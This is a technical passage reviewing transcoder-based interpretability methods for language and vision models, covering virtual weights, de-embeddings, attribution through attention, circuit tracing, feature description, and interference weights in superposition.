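The same calculation connects features to the model's vocabulary, which makes them easier to label. At the input end, Dunefsky and colleagues multiply the transposed embedding matrix by the target's encoder vector:

W_Eᵀ v

They call the result a de-embedding. It has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, equal to the dot product of that token's embedding with v. In the three-dimensional example, a token with the embedding (3, 1, 1) would score 2, and one with (0, 5, 2) would score −2. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames. Finding this did not require looking at any sentences that activate the feature.

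A de-embedding covers only the direct path from the embedding to the feature. It is informative in the first layer, where the residual stream contains little besides the embedding. A feature in a later layer may respond mostly to the outputs of earlier features, so its de-embedding can be uninformative. Researchers can instead de-embed the first-layer features most strongly connected to it.

Dunefsky and colleagues turn this into a score for some later features. They take the ten first-layer features with the strongest connections to the target, multiply each one's de-embedding by its connection strength, and add the results. This shortcut ignores the first-layer features' thresholds. Suppose a token scores −5 on a first-layer feature whose connection to the target is −2. This adds +10 to the token's score, although a direct input of −5 would normally leave the first-layer feature off, so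 that it contributes nothing.

The model multiplies the final residual stream by an unembedding matrix to give each vocabulary token a score, called its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The dot product of a feature's decoder vector with a token's unembedding vector is therefore how much one unit of the feature's activation directly raises that token's logit. Interpretability researchers call this direct logit attribution.

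Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so raw attributions can mislead. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens and a feature raises their logits by 4, 5 and 6. The first token becomes less likely even though its logit went up. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* subtracts the average unembedding vector before taking the dot product, which would turn these three effects into −1, 0 and 1. Direct logit attribution also leaves out any effects a feature has by activating later features, so it tends to describe features near the end of the network best.

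### Connections that pass through attention

So far, both features have been on the same token. A feature can also affect a target on a later token, but only if attention carries its output there. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which does two things. It works out how much the current token t should attend to each token s up to and including t, and it moves a transformed copy of each token's vector to t in that proportion. If α(t, s) is the proportion and x_s the stream at token s, the head adds

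Σ_s α(t, s) W_OV x_s

to the stream at t. W_OV, the head's value-output matrix, determines what the head copies. Taking the dot product with the target's encoder vector v and moving the matrix to the other side gives token s's contribution through the head:

α(t, s) (W_OVᵀ v)·x_s

The vector W_OVᵀ v works like an encoder vector for this route. Dunefsky and colleagues take its de-embedding to find the tokens that would most excite the target through this head. An earlier feature on token s, with activation z and decoder vector u, contributes

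z · α(t, s) · (u·W_OVᵀ v)

The first two factors depend on the prompt, while the last is a fixed number for each head.

Suppose a head copies the second coordinate of a token's vector into the first coordinate and discards the rest. For the target in the worked example, W_OVᵀ v is (0, 1, 0), so the connection through this head depends only on the second coordinate of a source's decoder vector, a coordinate that has no direct effect on the target. The connection is 1 for source A and 0 for source B. If A has an activation of 3 on an earlier token and the head gives that token half its attention, A contributes 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

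Two distant features can have very many of these connections. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each attention layer, so at each layer between the features, information can pass through one of the twelve heads or stay in the residual stream. Three layers allow 13³ = 2,197 routes, and five allow over 370,000. Kamath and colleagues note that this exponential growth makes it hard to work out how much each route contributes to a connection.

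On a single prompt, researchers can avoid listing the routes. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt, which makes all the routes linear, and a single backward pass adds them up. Without a prompt, there are no patterns to hold fixed, so the routes have to be listed separately.

The weights also contain information about where a head attends. Before the proportions are worked out, a head gives each pair of tokens a score, which is a sum of products between what is in the current token's stream and what is in the other token's. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* splits this score into pairs of features. If u_i is the decoder vector of a feature on the current token and u_j that of a feature on the other token, their pair has the fixed coefficient

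u_i·(W_Qᵀ W_K u_j)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. A large positive coefficient means that the head tends to attend from tokens with feature i to tokens with feature j. In many current models, the coefficient also varies with the tokens' positions, because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, rotary position embeddings change the matrices according to position.

### Building a graph for one prompt

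To find a whole circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues repeat these calculations backwards from a target. They run the model once on a prompt and store its activations. The search then goes as follows:

1. Calculate how much every earlier transcoder feature on the same token, every earlier attention head (separately for each token it reads from) and the token's own embedding contributed to the target.
2. Keep the N largest contributions. Each one starts a path.
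3. For the earliest item on each path, work out a new vector that plays the part of v. For a transcoder feature with encoder vector e and decoder vector u, it is (v·u)e. For a head, it is α(t, s)W_OVᵀ v.
4. Use the new vectors to calculate what contributed to each of those items, extend the paths by one step, and keep the N best.
5. Repeat for a chosen number of steps.

The new vector in step 3 includes the strength of the path so far. If A contributes 6 to the target and an earlier feature C supplies half of A's activation, the search computes C's contribution to the target through A as 3.

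A second procedure merges the paths into a graph. Paths often share their first steps, so the procedure counts each shared stretch only once. If one path from a year and another from a comma both pass through A, A's contribution in the graph is 6 rather than 12.

The search is greedy, so it discards weak items at each step without checking which earlier features contribute to them. A head might contribute only 1 because it carries +10 from one feature and −9 from another. If the search drops the head, it never finds either feature. The published algorithm also ranks contributions by signed value rather than magnitude, so it discards the most negative ones first. In the second row of the worked example, it would keep A and could easily drop B, even though B lowers the target's activation from 5 to 1.

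*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* offers an alternative called Hierarchical Attribution. It makes one backward pass from the output and removes any feature whose attribution is below a threshold as soon as the pass reaches it. Earlier features therefore receive no attribution through the removed features. On 20 prompts for indirect object identification, its graphs consistently recovered more of the output's logit than graphs of the same size from the standard method, which removes weak features only after the pass is complete. The paper did not compare Hierarchical Attribution with the greedy search.

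Ameisen and colleagues calculate the connections between all the active features and prune afterwards. To decide which features to keep, they take the absolute size of each connection into a feature, scale these sizes into shares that sum to 1, and multiply the shares along every path to the output. Because the shares use absolute sizes, this method can keep features that suppress the target. In the second row of the worked example, A would get a share of 0.6 and B a share of 0.4. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released in 2025, automates the procedure. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used it on language models with up to 14 billion parameters, restricting each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, and reports that a graph took between a few seconds and a minute or two.

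Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the same approach in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* to trace how image models recognise abstract concepts, such as anger, in icons. They follow only positive connections and divide the credit among those, which in the worked example would give A all the credit and B none. This makes their graphs simpler, but the graphs cannot show that a feature was weak because something suppressed it.

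### What remains without a prompt

Every graph in these studies is specific to one prompt, because the ranking of paths uses activations and attention patterns. But many of the numbers in a graph don't depend on the prompt. The table separates these from the ones that do.

| Connection | Fixed number | What the prompt supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Feature to later feature on the same token | v·u | The earlier feature's activation |
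| Token to feature (de-embedding) | v·(token's embedding) | Which token is present |
| Feature to output token | u·(token's unembedding − average unembedding) | The feature's activation |
| Feature to feature through one head | u·W_OVᵀ v | The earlier feature's activation and the attention pattern |
| Pair of features to a head's attention score | u_i·(W_Qᵀ W_K u_j) | Both activations |
| Chain of features on one token | Product of the virtual weights along the chain | The first feature's activation, and whether every later feature in the chain is active |

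With these numbers alone, a researcher can list everything that could directly excite or suppress a target feature, in order of strength per unit of activation. The list doesn't show how often a source is active, or whether it and the target are ever active together. Chains are harder to use without a prompt than single connections. If C connects to A with a weight of 0.5 and A connects to the target with a weight of 2, the chain has a strength of 1, but C affects the target through A only on inputs where A is active.

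### When the algebra fails

The derivation relied on several simplifications, and each of them leaves recognisable signs when it fails.

The target has to be active. When it isn't, its sources can have large positive contributions and removing them may change nothing, as in the third row of the worked example. This problem is hard to see in a graph for one prompt, which normally includes only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features that lead the model to say it can't answer. Features for familiar names suppress them. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, which is part of the reason the model answers, but because they are off they are missing from the graph. A sign of this problem is a difference in behaviour between two similar prompts that neither graph explains. Ameisen and colleagues found the missing features by pairing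 prompts about a known name with prompts about an unknown one, such as "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

The stream also has to keep the same scale. Before each layer, an operation called LayerNorm rescales the stream, dividing it by a number that depends on the whole stream. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this number as a constant and estimate it on the prompt by comparing the stream's length before and after LayerNorm. Ding and colleagues make the same assumption for image models. The constant multiplies all the direct contributions to a target on one token equally, so it doesn't affect their order, though it does affect whether they are large enough to overcome the target's bias.

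Suppose A is active at 3 and B is off, so the target's activation is 5. A third feature, with a virtual weight of 0 to the target, then doubles the length of the stream. LayerNorm halves A's contribution from 6 to 3, and the target falls to 2. If switching off a feature with no connection to the target changes the target's activation, rescaling is a likely cause. An intervention that moves later activations in the predicted direction but by the wrong amount also suggests rescaling. Ameisen and colleagues saw errors of this kind grow over successive layers, and suspect that holding the scale constant causes them.

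Holding attention patterns fixed makes a graph uninformative when the important step is deciding where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". Their graph shows the earlier "Sally" feeding directly into the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt" the first time. This failure typically appears as a direct connection from a word to its repetition, or as a word that obviously matters to the task but has almost no connections in the graph.

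Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. For the same prompt, they found that the relevant heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from those heads' input at the "Sally" token, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. But a head's attention to one token also depends on the other tokens' scores, and their method can't automatically identify which of those tokens matter. They also replaced the transcoders in their graphs with SAEs on the residual stream to keep the number of paths through attention manageable. As a result, connections through MLP layers are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt at hand, which is the problem that transcoders solve.

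Finally, the derivation replaced each MLP layer's output with its transcoder's approximation. If researchers ignore the approximation error, the listed contributions won't add up to the target's actual activation. Dunefsky and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small, where a feature responds to "caught" as a participle. In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the preceding MLP layers, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders preserved the response to the word but lost much of the grammatical distinction, so a circuit built from their features would explain the distinction poorly.

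The alternative is to add the difference to the graph as an error node, a source that contributes to later features but has no inputs. The contributions then add up exactly even when the transcoder is poor, so researchers have to check how much of the total comes from error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They could see which features led to the refusal but could not trace those features back to the words that had triggered them.

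## What transcoder weights have shown in trained models

The fixed connections between transcoder features are easy to compute, but not necessarily informative. The most direct test so far is to use them to work out what a feature responds to without reading any of the text that activates it.

### Identifying a feature without seeing the text

Dunefsky and colleagues ran nine of these "blind case studies" on GPT-2 small. They picked features at random from the layer 8 transcoder (the ninth of twelve layers, counting from 0) and formed a hypothesis about each one before looking at the text that activated it. A researcher who reads the text first may look for a circuit that confirms an existing idea and ignore connections that don't fit.

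The rules did not let them see the words of any prompt. They could run the model on hidden prompts, refer to prompts and tokens by number, and use the resulting activations and circuits. They could also use anything computed from weights, including de-embeddings.

For feature 355, they ran 12,800 prompts and found 11 on which its activation exceeded 11. They started with token 37 of prompt 5701, where the activation was 11.91. Searching backwards from the feature gave them these sources:

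| Token | Source | What the weights suggested |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Two layer 0 features | Their top de-embedding tokens were variants of a semicolon |
| 36 | A layer 0 feature | Its top tokens were years, such as 1973 and 1971 |
| 35 | A layer 6 feature | Its strongest layer 0 connections were to features for Eastern European surnames and for English surnames |
| 31 | A layer 0 feature | Its top token was an open parenthesis |

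They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in parenthetical citations. A second prompt gave a similar pattern, along with a feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". When they finally looked at the text, they found "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" in the first prompt, and the other top examples also fitted the guess.

The layer 6 feature is a real case of the surname puzzle. Its strong connections to both kinds of surname suggest that it responds to surnames in general.

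Many of the feature's top examples had a comma before the year, but the search never found a comma feature. To test whether the comma mattered, Dunefsky and colleagues compared "(Leisman, 1976;" with "(Leisman 1976;". The feature's activation was 12.48 with the comma and 12.13 without it, so the circuit correctly omitted the comma. When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers, the activations were 4.86 with the comma and 4.91 without it. The comma again made little difference, but the activations were only about 40% of their original values.

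In this study, the weights showed what each source responds to, and the activations showed which sources mattered and where they were. The activations also revealed much of the hidden text, because layer 0 features mostly respond to single tokens. The search found a feature for "P" at token 32 and one for "ck" at token 34, which together make up most of the name "Poeck".

### Hiding the first layer's activations

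To close this loophole, Dunefsky and colleagues ran "restricted" studies, in which they could not look at which layer 0 features were active on a prompt. They could still use the weights to list the layer 0 features with the strongest connections to a later feature. They report six restricted studies out of eight in the main text, but list nine studies in the appendix, seven of them restricted.

| Feature | Restricted? | Guess | What the feature responded to | Their verdict |
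|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | No | Semicolons in academic citations | As guessed | Success |
| 235 | No | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 1447 | Yes | The single token "All" | As guessed | Success |
| 6569 | Yes | Someone telling or saying something in an interview | As guessed | Success |
| 4911 | Yes | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | As guessed | Success |
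| 6414 | Yes | Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | As guessed | Success |
| 2725 | Yes | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Yes | Phrases like "with a total estimated..." | Local context | Failure |
| 9030 | Yes | Biology as a subject of study | Scientific subjects, including chemistry, psychology and economics | Failure |

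The restricted studies produced four successes, one near-success and two failures. The easiest case was feature 1447. A layer 7 feature on the same token contributed 3.5 to it, while no earlier token contributed more than 0.23. That layer 7 feature was strongly connected to a layer 0 feature for "All". Feature 6569 depended more on context. Its connections on the current token pointed to "interview", and its connections through attention heads pointed to "In", "said" and "told".

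Feature 479 also depended on context, but here the guess was wrong. Most of the contributions came from earlier tokens, and the connections through attention were often hard to interpret. All three prompts that Dunefsky and colleagues examined led to a feature for "estimated", along with others for words such as "total", "length" and "revenue". The guess based on these features matched many of the examples that activated feature 479 most strongly, but many of the weaker examples looked quite different. Dunefsky and colleagues had chosen all three prompts from the six on which the feature was most active, so the guess described only its strongest activations.

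Several of the errors were about how general a feature is. The guess for feature 9030 was too narrow, and the guess for feature 235 was too broad. The weights had linked feature 235 to a layer 0 feature for both "captured" and "caught", but no synonyms appeared among feature 235's top examples. This is disappointing because input-independent connections are supposed to help determine how general a feature is, but they don't show whether a source ever becomes active enough to trigger the feature by itself.

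The results are encouraging for such a strict test, but they cover only nine features in one layer of a small model. The same researchers made the guesses and judged them, and one success was a correct prediction that a feature would make little sense. No comparison group tried to identify the same features without the weights, so we can't tell how much the weights helped.

### Which years come next?

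Dunefsky and colleagues also studied a whole behaviour, GPT-2 small's tendency to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found that the layer 10 MLP is important for this and had studied its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoder features instead.

On one prompt, the backwards search led to features in layer 10, which earlier features had activated through head 1 of layer 9. The researchers then ran the model on all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where YY is a two-digit number, and picked out the layer 10 features whose activations varied most across them.

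The layer 0 features with the strongest fixed connections to these features through that head had two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The output weights also match the features' activations. The three features with the highest variance raise the logits of years later than those they respond to most, and lower the logits of earlier years.

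The weights therefore describe both ends of the mechanism, but the researchers needed activations to find it. Layers 0 to 10 contain 132 attention heads and the layer 10 transcoder has 24,576 features, giving over three million head-feature pairs. Picking out the greater-than circuit among these pairs from the weights alone would be hard.

To measure how well a few features explain the behaviour, Dunefsky and colleagues added up the model's probabilities for two-digit years after the starting year and subtracted its probabilities for the other years. If 90% of the probability is on later years, the score is 0.8. They kept only the k features with the highest variance, set the others to zero, and averaged the score over the 100 prompts. They then did the same with the neurons of the original layer.

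With fewer than 24 features, the transcoder scored better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, number 5315, made the score drop sharply. A few features recovered most of the original model's score, but even the full transcoder did not match it.

The drop shows that variance is a poor way to choose features. Variance measures how much a feature's activation changes between prompts, regardless of its effect on the answer. It also depends on the scale of the activations, which can differ between features that do the same thing. A better ranking would multiply each feature's activation by its effect on later years relative to earlier ones, which can be read from the weights.

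Feature 5315 raises the logits of all the years by about the same amount, and Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this might explain the drop. But an equal increase in every logit leaves the score unchanged, so it explains why the feature doesn't improve the score, but not why the feature lowers it. One possible cause is the rescaling of the residual stream before the output, since a large contribution that doesn't distinguish between years would shrink the differences created by other features. The feature might also affect the output indirectly through layer 11.

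### Circuits traced on chosen inputs

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* describes a smaller circuit in GPT-2 small that shows more clearly how attention changes the effect of a fixed connection. In this circuit, a feature in layer 1 activates on text inside square brackets. An open-bracket feature in layer 0 excites it and a closing-bracket feature suppresses it, mostly through a single attention head. The connections through this head have fixed strengths, but the head attends most to an open bracket just after it appears and less as the sentence continues, so the bracket's effect fades.

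The researchers measured these contributions on a template with one pair of brackets inside another. After the inner pair had closed, the open-bracket feature contributed 314% of the target's activation, so other sources must have cancelled about two thirds of that. Someone who knew only that the open-bracket feature was active would have greatly overestimated the target's activation.

The paper's "edge invariance" claim is that a feature will usually fire again when its main source does, unless something new suppresses it. The bracket circuit is consistent with this claim, but the researchers tested it only on a template. Another circuit in the paper copies the "M" of "WebM" from earlier in a sentence, and the researchers traced it on one sentence they wrote for the purpose. In that sentence, an "M" feature from layer 0 supplied 35% of the target's activation. Neither experiment shows how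 reliably the same sources activate these targets in ordinary text.

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* has the same limitation. It traces how a model identified one cell as endothelial, the type that lines blood vessels, from a list of 128 genes. Features for three genes known to be associated with endothelial cells contributed strongly. But this result comes from one cell, and only 7 of 20 randomly chosen features corresponded to particular genes or gene families.

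### Describing features automatically

Blind case studies take too much work to repeat for every feature in a model. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automate part of the process with a method called WeightLens. It describes a feature by the tokens that activate it, and needs neither a dataset nor another language model to write the descriptions. It works through the network from the first layer to the last:

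1. Compute the feature's de-embedding and its direct effect on each output token. Keep the tokens whose scores are unusually high, at least 4 standard deviations above the average for GPT-2 and 4.5 for the other models.
2. Compute the feature's connections from every earlier layer. Keep those at least 3 standard deviations above the average, and add the tokens that describe those earlier features to the list of candidates.
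3. Run the model on each candidate input token by itself, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.
4. Combine different forms of the same word. The description can also include the output tokens from the first step, which the method has no way to check.

The third step uses activations, so WeightLens doesn't rely on weights alone. It needs this check because a threshold of 3 standard deviations is fairly loose. If connection strengths followed a bell curve, about 22 of the roughly 16,000 features in each earlier Gemma layer would pass by chance. For example, the check removed a strong connection from a feature for FAQ pages to a feature for insects that live on plants.

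Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested WeightLens on about 250 features per layer in Gemma 2 2B. They compared its descriptions with those on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, and with those from MaxAct*. Both of these use a language model to describe a feature from text that strongly activates it. Another language model helped to score all the descriptions on four measures:

- Clarity is how well the description lets a language model write text that activates the feature.
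- Responsiveness is how much more strongly the feature activates on existing text that matches the description than on other text.
- Purity is how far the feature activates only on matching text.
- Faithfulness is how much changing the feature's activation changes the amount of the described concept in the model's output.

The table gives the averages of the scores for ten layers.

| Method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
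|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

WeightLens had the highest clarity in all ten layers, but usually the lowest purity. The tokens it identifies activate the feature, but they often leave out other things that activate it. All three methods had low faithfulness scores, which means that changing one feature rarely had much effect on the output. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since other parts of the model can make up for the change.

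The claim that WeightLens matches or beats the other methods covers only features that don't depend on context. WeightLens produced checked descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma and Llama it did worst in the middle layers, where many features respond only to specific contexts. The features it couldn't describe also tended to have poor descriptions on Neuronpedia, so many may be hard to describe with any current method.

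The check can also remove words that correctly describe a feature. One layer 3 feature in Gemma activates on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. The weights correctly connect it to an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". However, these words don't activate the layer 3 feature on their own, so WeightLens discards them. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature but is unrelated to plotting.

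De-embeddings can be misleading in later layers as well. A layer 20 feature in Gemma responds to "all", but its top de-embedding tokens were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. The useful evidence was a very strong connection from a layer 18 feature whose top tokens were "All", "all" and "ALL".

For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues offer a second method, CircuitLens. It runs the model on a dataset and takes 100 examples across a feature's whole range of activation, which avoids the problem that misled the researchers about feature 479. In each example, it finds the earlier tokens that contributed most through attention and hides the rest. It also checks which next tokens the feature helped produce. It then groups examples with similar circuits, and a language model describes each group and combines the descriptions.

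Transcoder weights can reveal what a feature does as well as what activates it. One layer 21 feature fires on the word "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly helps produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

Running WeightLens and CircuitLens on the same examples shows that weights help even when activations are available. On a dataset of 24 million tokens, including WeightLens's tokens raised CircuitLens's average clarity from 0.43 to 0.51. Clarity improved in nine of the ten layers and did not change in the other. The gain was only 0.01 in layer 12, where most features respond to very specific contexts.

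### Reading the weights of image models

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, apply cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each patch like a token. They compare three kinds of model: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and a supervised model they call ViT, which learned to classify labelled images from the ImageNet dataset. They trained a CLT for each model on 250 million tokens from ImageNet, with 6,144 features per layer.

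They call the network of connections between features a "global concept circuit". To build it, they compute the fixed connection between each pair of features from the weights and multiply it by how often the two features are active together on the images they ran. They describe the result as input-invariant, but it depends on which images they used.

The full network is too large to read, so researchers extract a smaller circuit for each class, such as "cat". They run images of the class through the network, take the most active features in the last layer, and follow the strongest connections backwards from them. Choosing the starting features therefore also requires activations.

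To test these circuits, Chen and colleagues picked 50 ImageNet classes at random. For each class, they took the ten earlier features with the strongest connections, fixed each feature's activation at its average value, and measured the model's accuracy. They repeated the test with ten features chosen at random, by raw weights alone, or by how often features were active together.

| Model | Original accuracy | Random features | Raw weights | Active together | Both combined |
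|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Raw weights identified features that matter: removing those features lowered accuracy in every model, and by more than removing random ones. Removing the features chosen by the combined score lowered accuracy much more in CLIP (0.38, compared with 0.12 for raw weights) and ViT (0.26, compared with 0.10). The difference was small in DINO. Removing random features from CLIP raised its accuracy by 0.06, so differences of about that size may not mean much.

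This is better evidence about features than about connections. Removing a feature removes all its effects on the network, so accuracy could fall even if the connection that led the researchers to the feature did nothing. A more direct test would block only that connection.

Chen and colleagues also compare the models by summing the connections between layers. CLIP's strongest connections are between deep layers, DINO's are mainly between early and middle layers, and ViT's are mostly between neighbouring layers. The researchers link these patterns to the models' known strengths, such as DINO's usefulness for tasks that label every part of an image. This explanation is plausible, but they tuned the CLT settings on one CLIP model and used them for all the others, so some of the differences may reflect how well the settings suited each model.

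Researchers can also use these circuits to find shortcuts, where a model relies on something that often appears with an object but isn't part of it. Chen and colleagues look for features that connect strongly to a class but are rarely active with it in a broader collection of images. In the supervised model, they found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which match shortcuts found in earlier research. They also removed background cues from a classifier that tends to mistake waterbirds on land for landbirds, which raised its accuracy on those images from 0.48 to 0.71. However, that experiment used circuits traced on particular images, so it provides little evidence about reading weights.

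A more basic problem is that the method for finding shortcuts can confuse them with the meaningless weights that arise in a crowded residual stream, since either can appear as a strong connection between two features that are rarely active together. Multiplying the weight by how often the features are active together reduces this risk. The graffiti and bird-feeder examples are convincing, but two classes are too few to show how often the method would make this mistake.

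## Separating useful connections from interference

Two features can have a large virtual weight between them that doesn't help the model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights, meaning connections through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

### Why unrelated features are connected

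A residual stream with d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Models represent far more than d features, so many pairs of features must have nonzero dot products.

A short calculation gives the minimum size of the unwanted weights. Suppose each of n features should excite only its own counterpart in a later layer, with a weight of 1. The virtual weights form an n × n table with 1s on the diagonal. They all pass through the d-dimensional stream, so the table has a rank of at most d, and its squared entries must add up to at least n²/d. The diagonal supplies only n of that total, so the average squared weight off the diagonal is at least

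(n/d − 1) / (n − 1)

The GPT-2 small transcoders have 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, so the typical unwanted weight is at least 0.036. That is small compared with 1, but the table has about 600 million unwanted weights. If they followed a bell curve, the largest would exceed 0.2.

The target in the earlier worked example has the encoder vector (1, 0, −1) and a bias of −1. Source A has a weight of 2 onto it, and source B has a weight of −2. If we add a source D with the decoder vector (0, 0, −4), its weight onto the target is (1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (−1 × −4) = 4, so D ranks first among the sources by weight.

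Suppose, however, that whenever D is active at 1, B is active at 2 and A is off. D contributes 4, B contributes −4, and with the bias the total is −1, so the target stays off. Deleting the connection from D would lower the total to −5, and the target would still be off. D's output matters to another feature, with the encoder vector (3, 0, −1), to which D contributes 4 and B contributes 0. D has a weight of 4 onto our target only because the target and this other feature both read the third coordinate.

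In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Chris Olah described this as weight superposition: if features share dimensions, the weights between them have to share dimensions too. Let p_i be the direction of feature i in one layer, q_j the direction of feature j in the next, and W*_ij the ideal weight between them. The compressed weight matrix is roughly the sum of W*_ij q_j p_iᵀ over all pairs. The connection from feature k to feature l in this matrix therefore includes, from every other pair, the amount

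W*_ij (p_i·p_k)(q_j·q_l)

If two source features overlap by 0.3 and their targets overlap by 0.2, an ideal weight of 5 between one source and its target adds 0.3 to the weight between the other source and its target. If both sources have the same target, the target overlap is 1 and the addition is 1.5. Olah notes that these additions can also be helpful. For example, if Polish and English surname features should both excite a general surname feature, an overlap between them strengthens both connections.

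### A toy model with a known circuit

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied interference in networks where they knew the correct circuit in advance. They present the work as an informal note and ask readers to have low confidence in it. Their simplest network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

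Each feature is active on 2% of inputs. The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. Since each feature should connect only to itself, 100 of the 10,000 weights belong to the circuit and the other 9,900 are unwanted.

Olah and colleagues trained this network twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. When they trained the networks for longer, the useful weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still didn't agree.

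Turner and colleagues compare two main definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a weight and its ideal value. The second is based on the loss, and classes a weight as interference if removing it alone doesn't raise the loss. For example, if a weight should be 1 but is 0.7, it contains −0.3 of interference by the first definition but is entirely useful by the second. They adopt the loss definition, which has the advantage that it can be applied without knowing the ideal weights.

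In the simple network, nearly all the interference weights are smaller than the useful ones, so a size threshold would be enough to separate them. This is harder in real models. In an earlier one-layer language model, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) had useful and interfering weights of similar sizes. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap by replacing the one-to-one circuit with a random sparse one, y = ReLU(Ax + v), and compressing 128 features into 16 dimensions. They could not find a version that stayed realistic when trained to convergence, so it is unclear how well the toy model represents a fully trained model.

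Another version is closer to the problem of features that never act together. It has two sets of 100 features, and each input contains features from only one set. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because a negative weight between features that never occur together does no harm. The target should be off whenever the source is on, and ReLU turns any negative total into zero. If the weight is positive, something else has to cancel it to keep the target off.

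Researchers might be able to recover the ideal weights from the compressed ones with compressed sensing, a set of techniques for recovering sparse signals from a few measurements, if the compressed weights were a sum of ideal ones. Olah and colleagues now doubt that they always are. For example, if a network has to double two features and stores them in one dimension, as +1 and −1, the sum formula gives 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4. The correct compressed weight is 2, because doubling the value in that dimension doubles either feature.

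They also tested four ways to identify useful weights with little computation: the size of the weight, its average effect on the target, the same average weighted by the target's activity, and how often the weight has any effect. They counted a weight as useful if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. These scores looked much better when judged by how much of the total benefit they captured than by how many useful weights they found, because missing a barely useful weight loses little of the benefit.

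### Weighting connections by activity

Neither definition is practical for a large model. A cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features has about 50 trillion pairs of features that could be connected, and the loss definition requires testing each pair separately.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore used averages of feature activations. In their 18-layer model, they had looked at the largest virtual weights of a feature that leads the model to say the name of a game, and many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They rescaled each weight in two ways. Let V be the virtual weight from source i to target j, a_i and a_j their activations on a token, and E the average over all tokens. The expected residual attribution, which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is

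ERA = V × E[a_i, counted only where a_j > 0]

The target-weighted version is

TWERA = V × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

ERA averages the source's contribution to the target over the whole dataset, counting tokens where the target is inactive as zero. TWERA averages the contribution only over tokens where the target is active, and gives more weight to those where it is strongly active. Ameisen and colleagues preferred TWERA because weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning.

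Here are both scores for the toy target on 1,000 tokens. The target has an activation of 5 on 20 of them. A activates it on ten of these, and a new source, E, activates it on the other ten. B is active on 50 other tokens, where it keeps the target off.

| Source | Virtual weight | Tokens shared with the target | Activation on those tokens | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 3 | 0.06 | 3 |
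| E | 0.5 | 10 | 12 | 0.06 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

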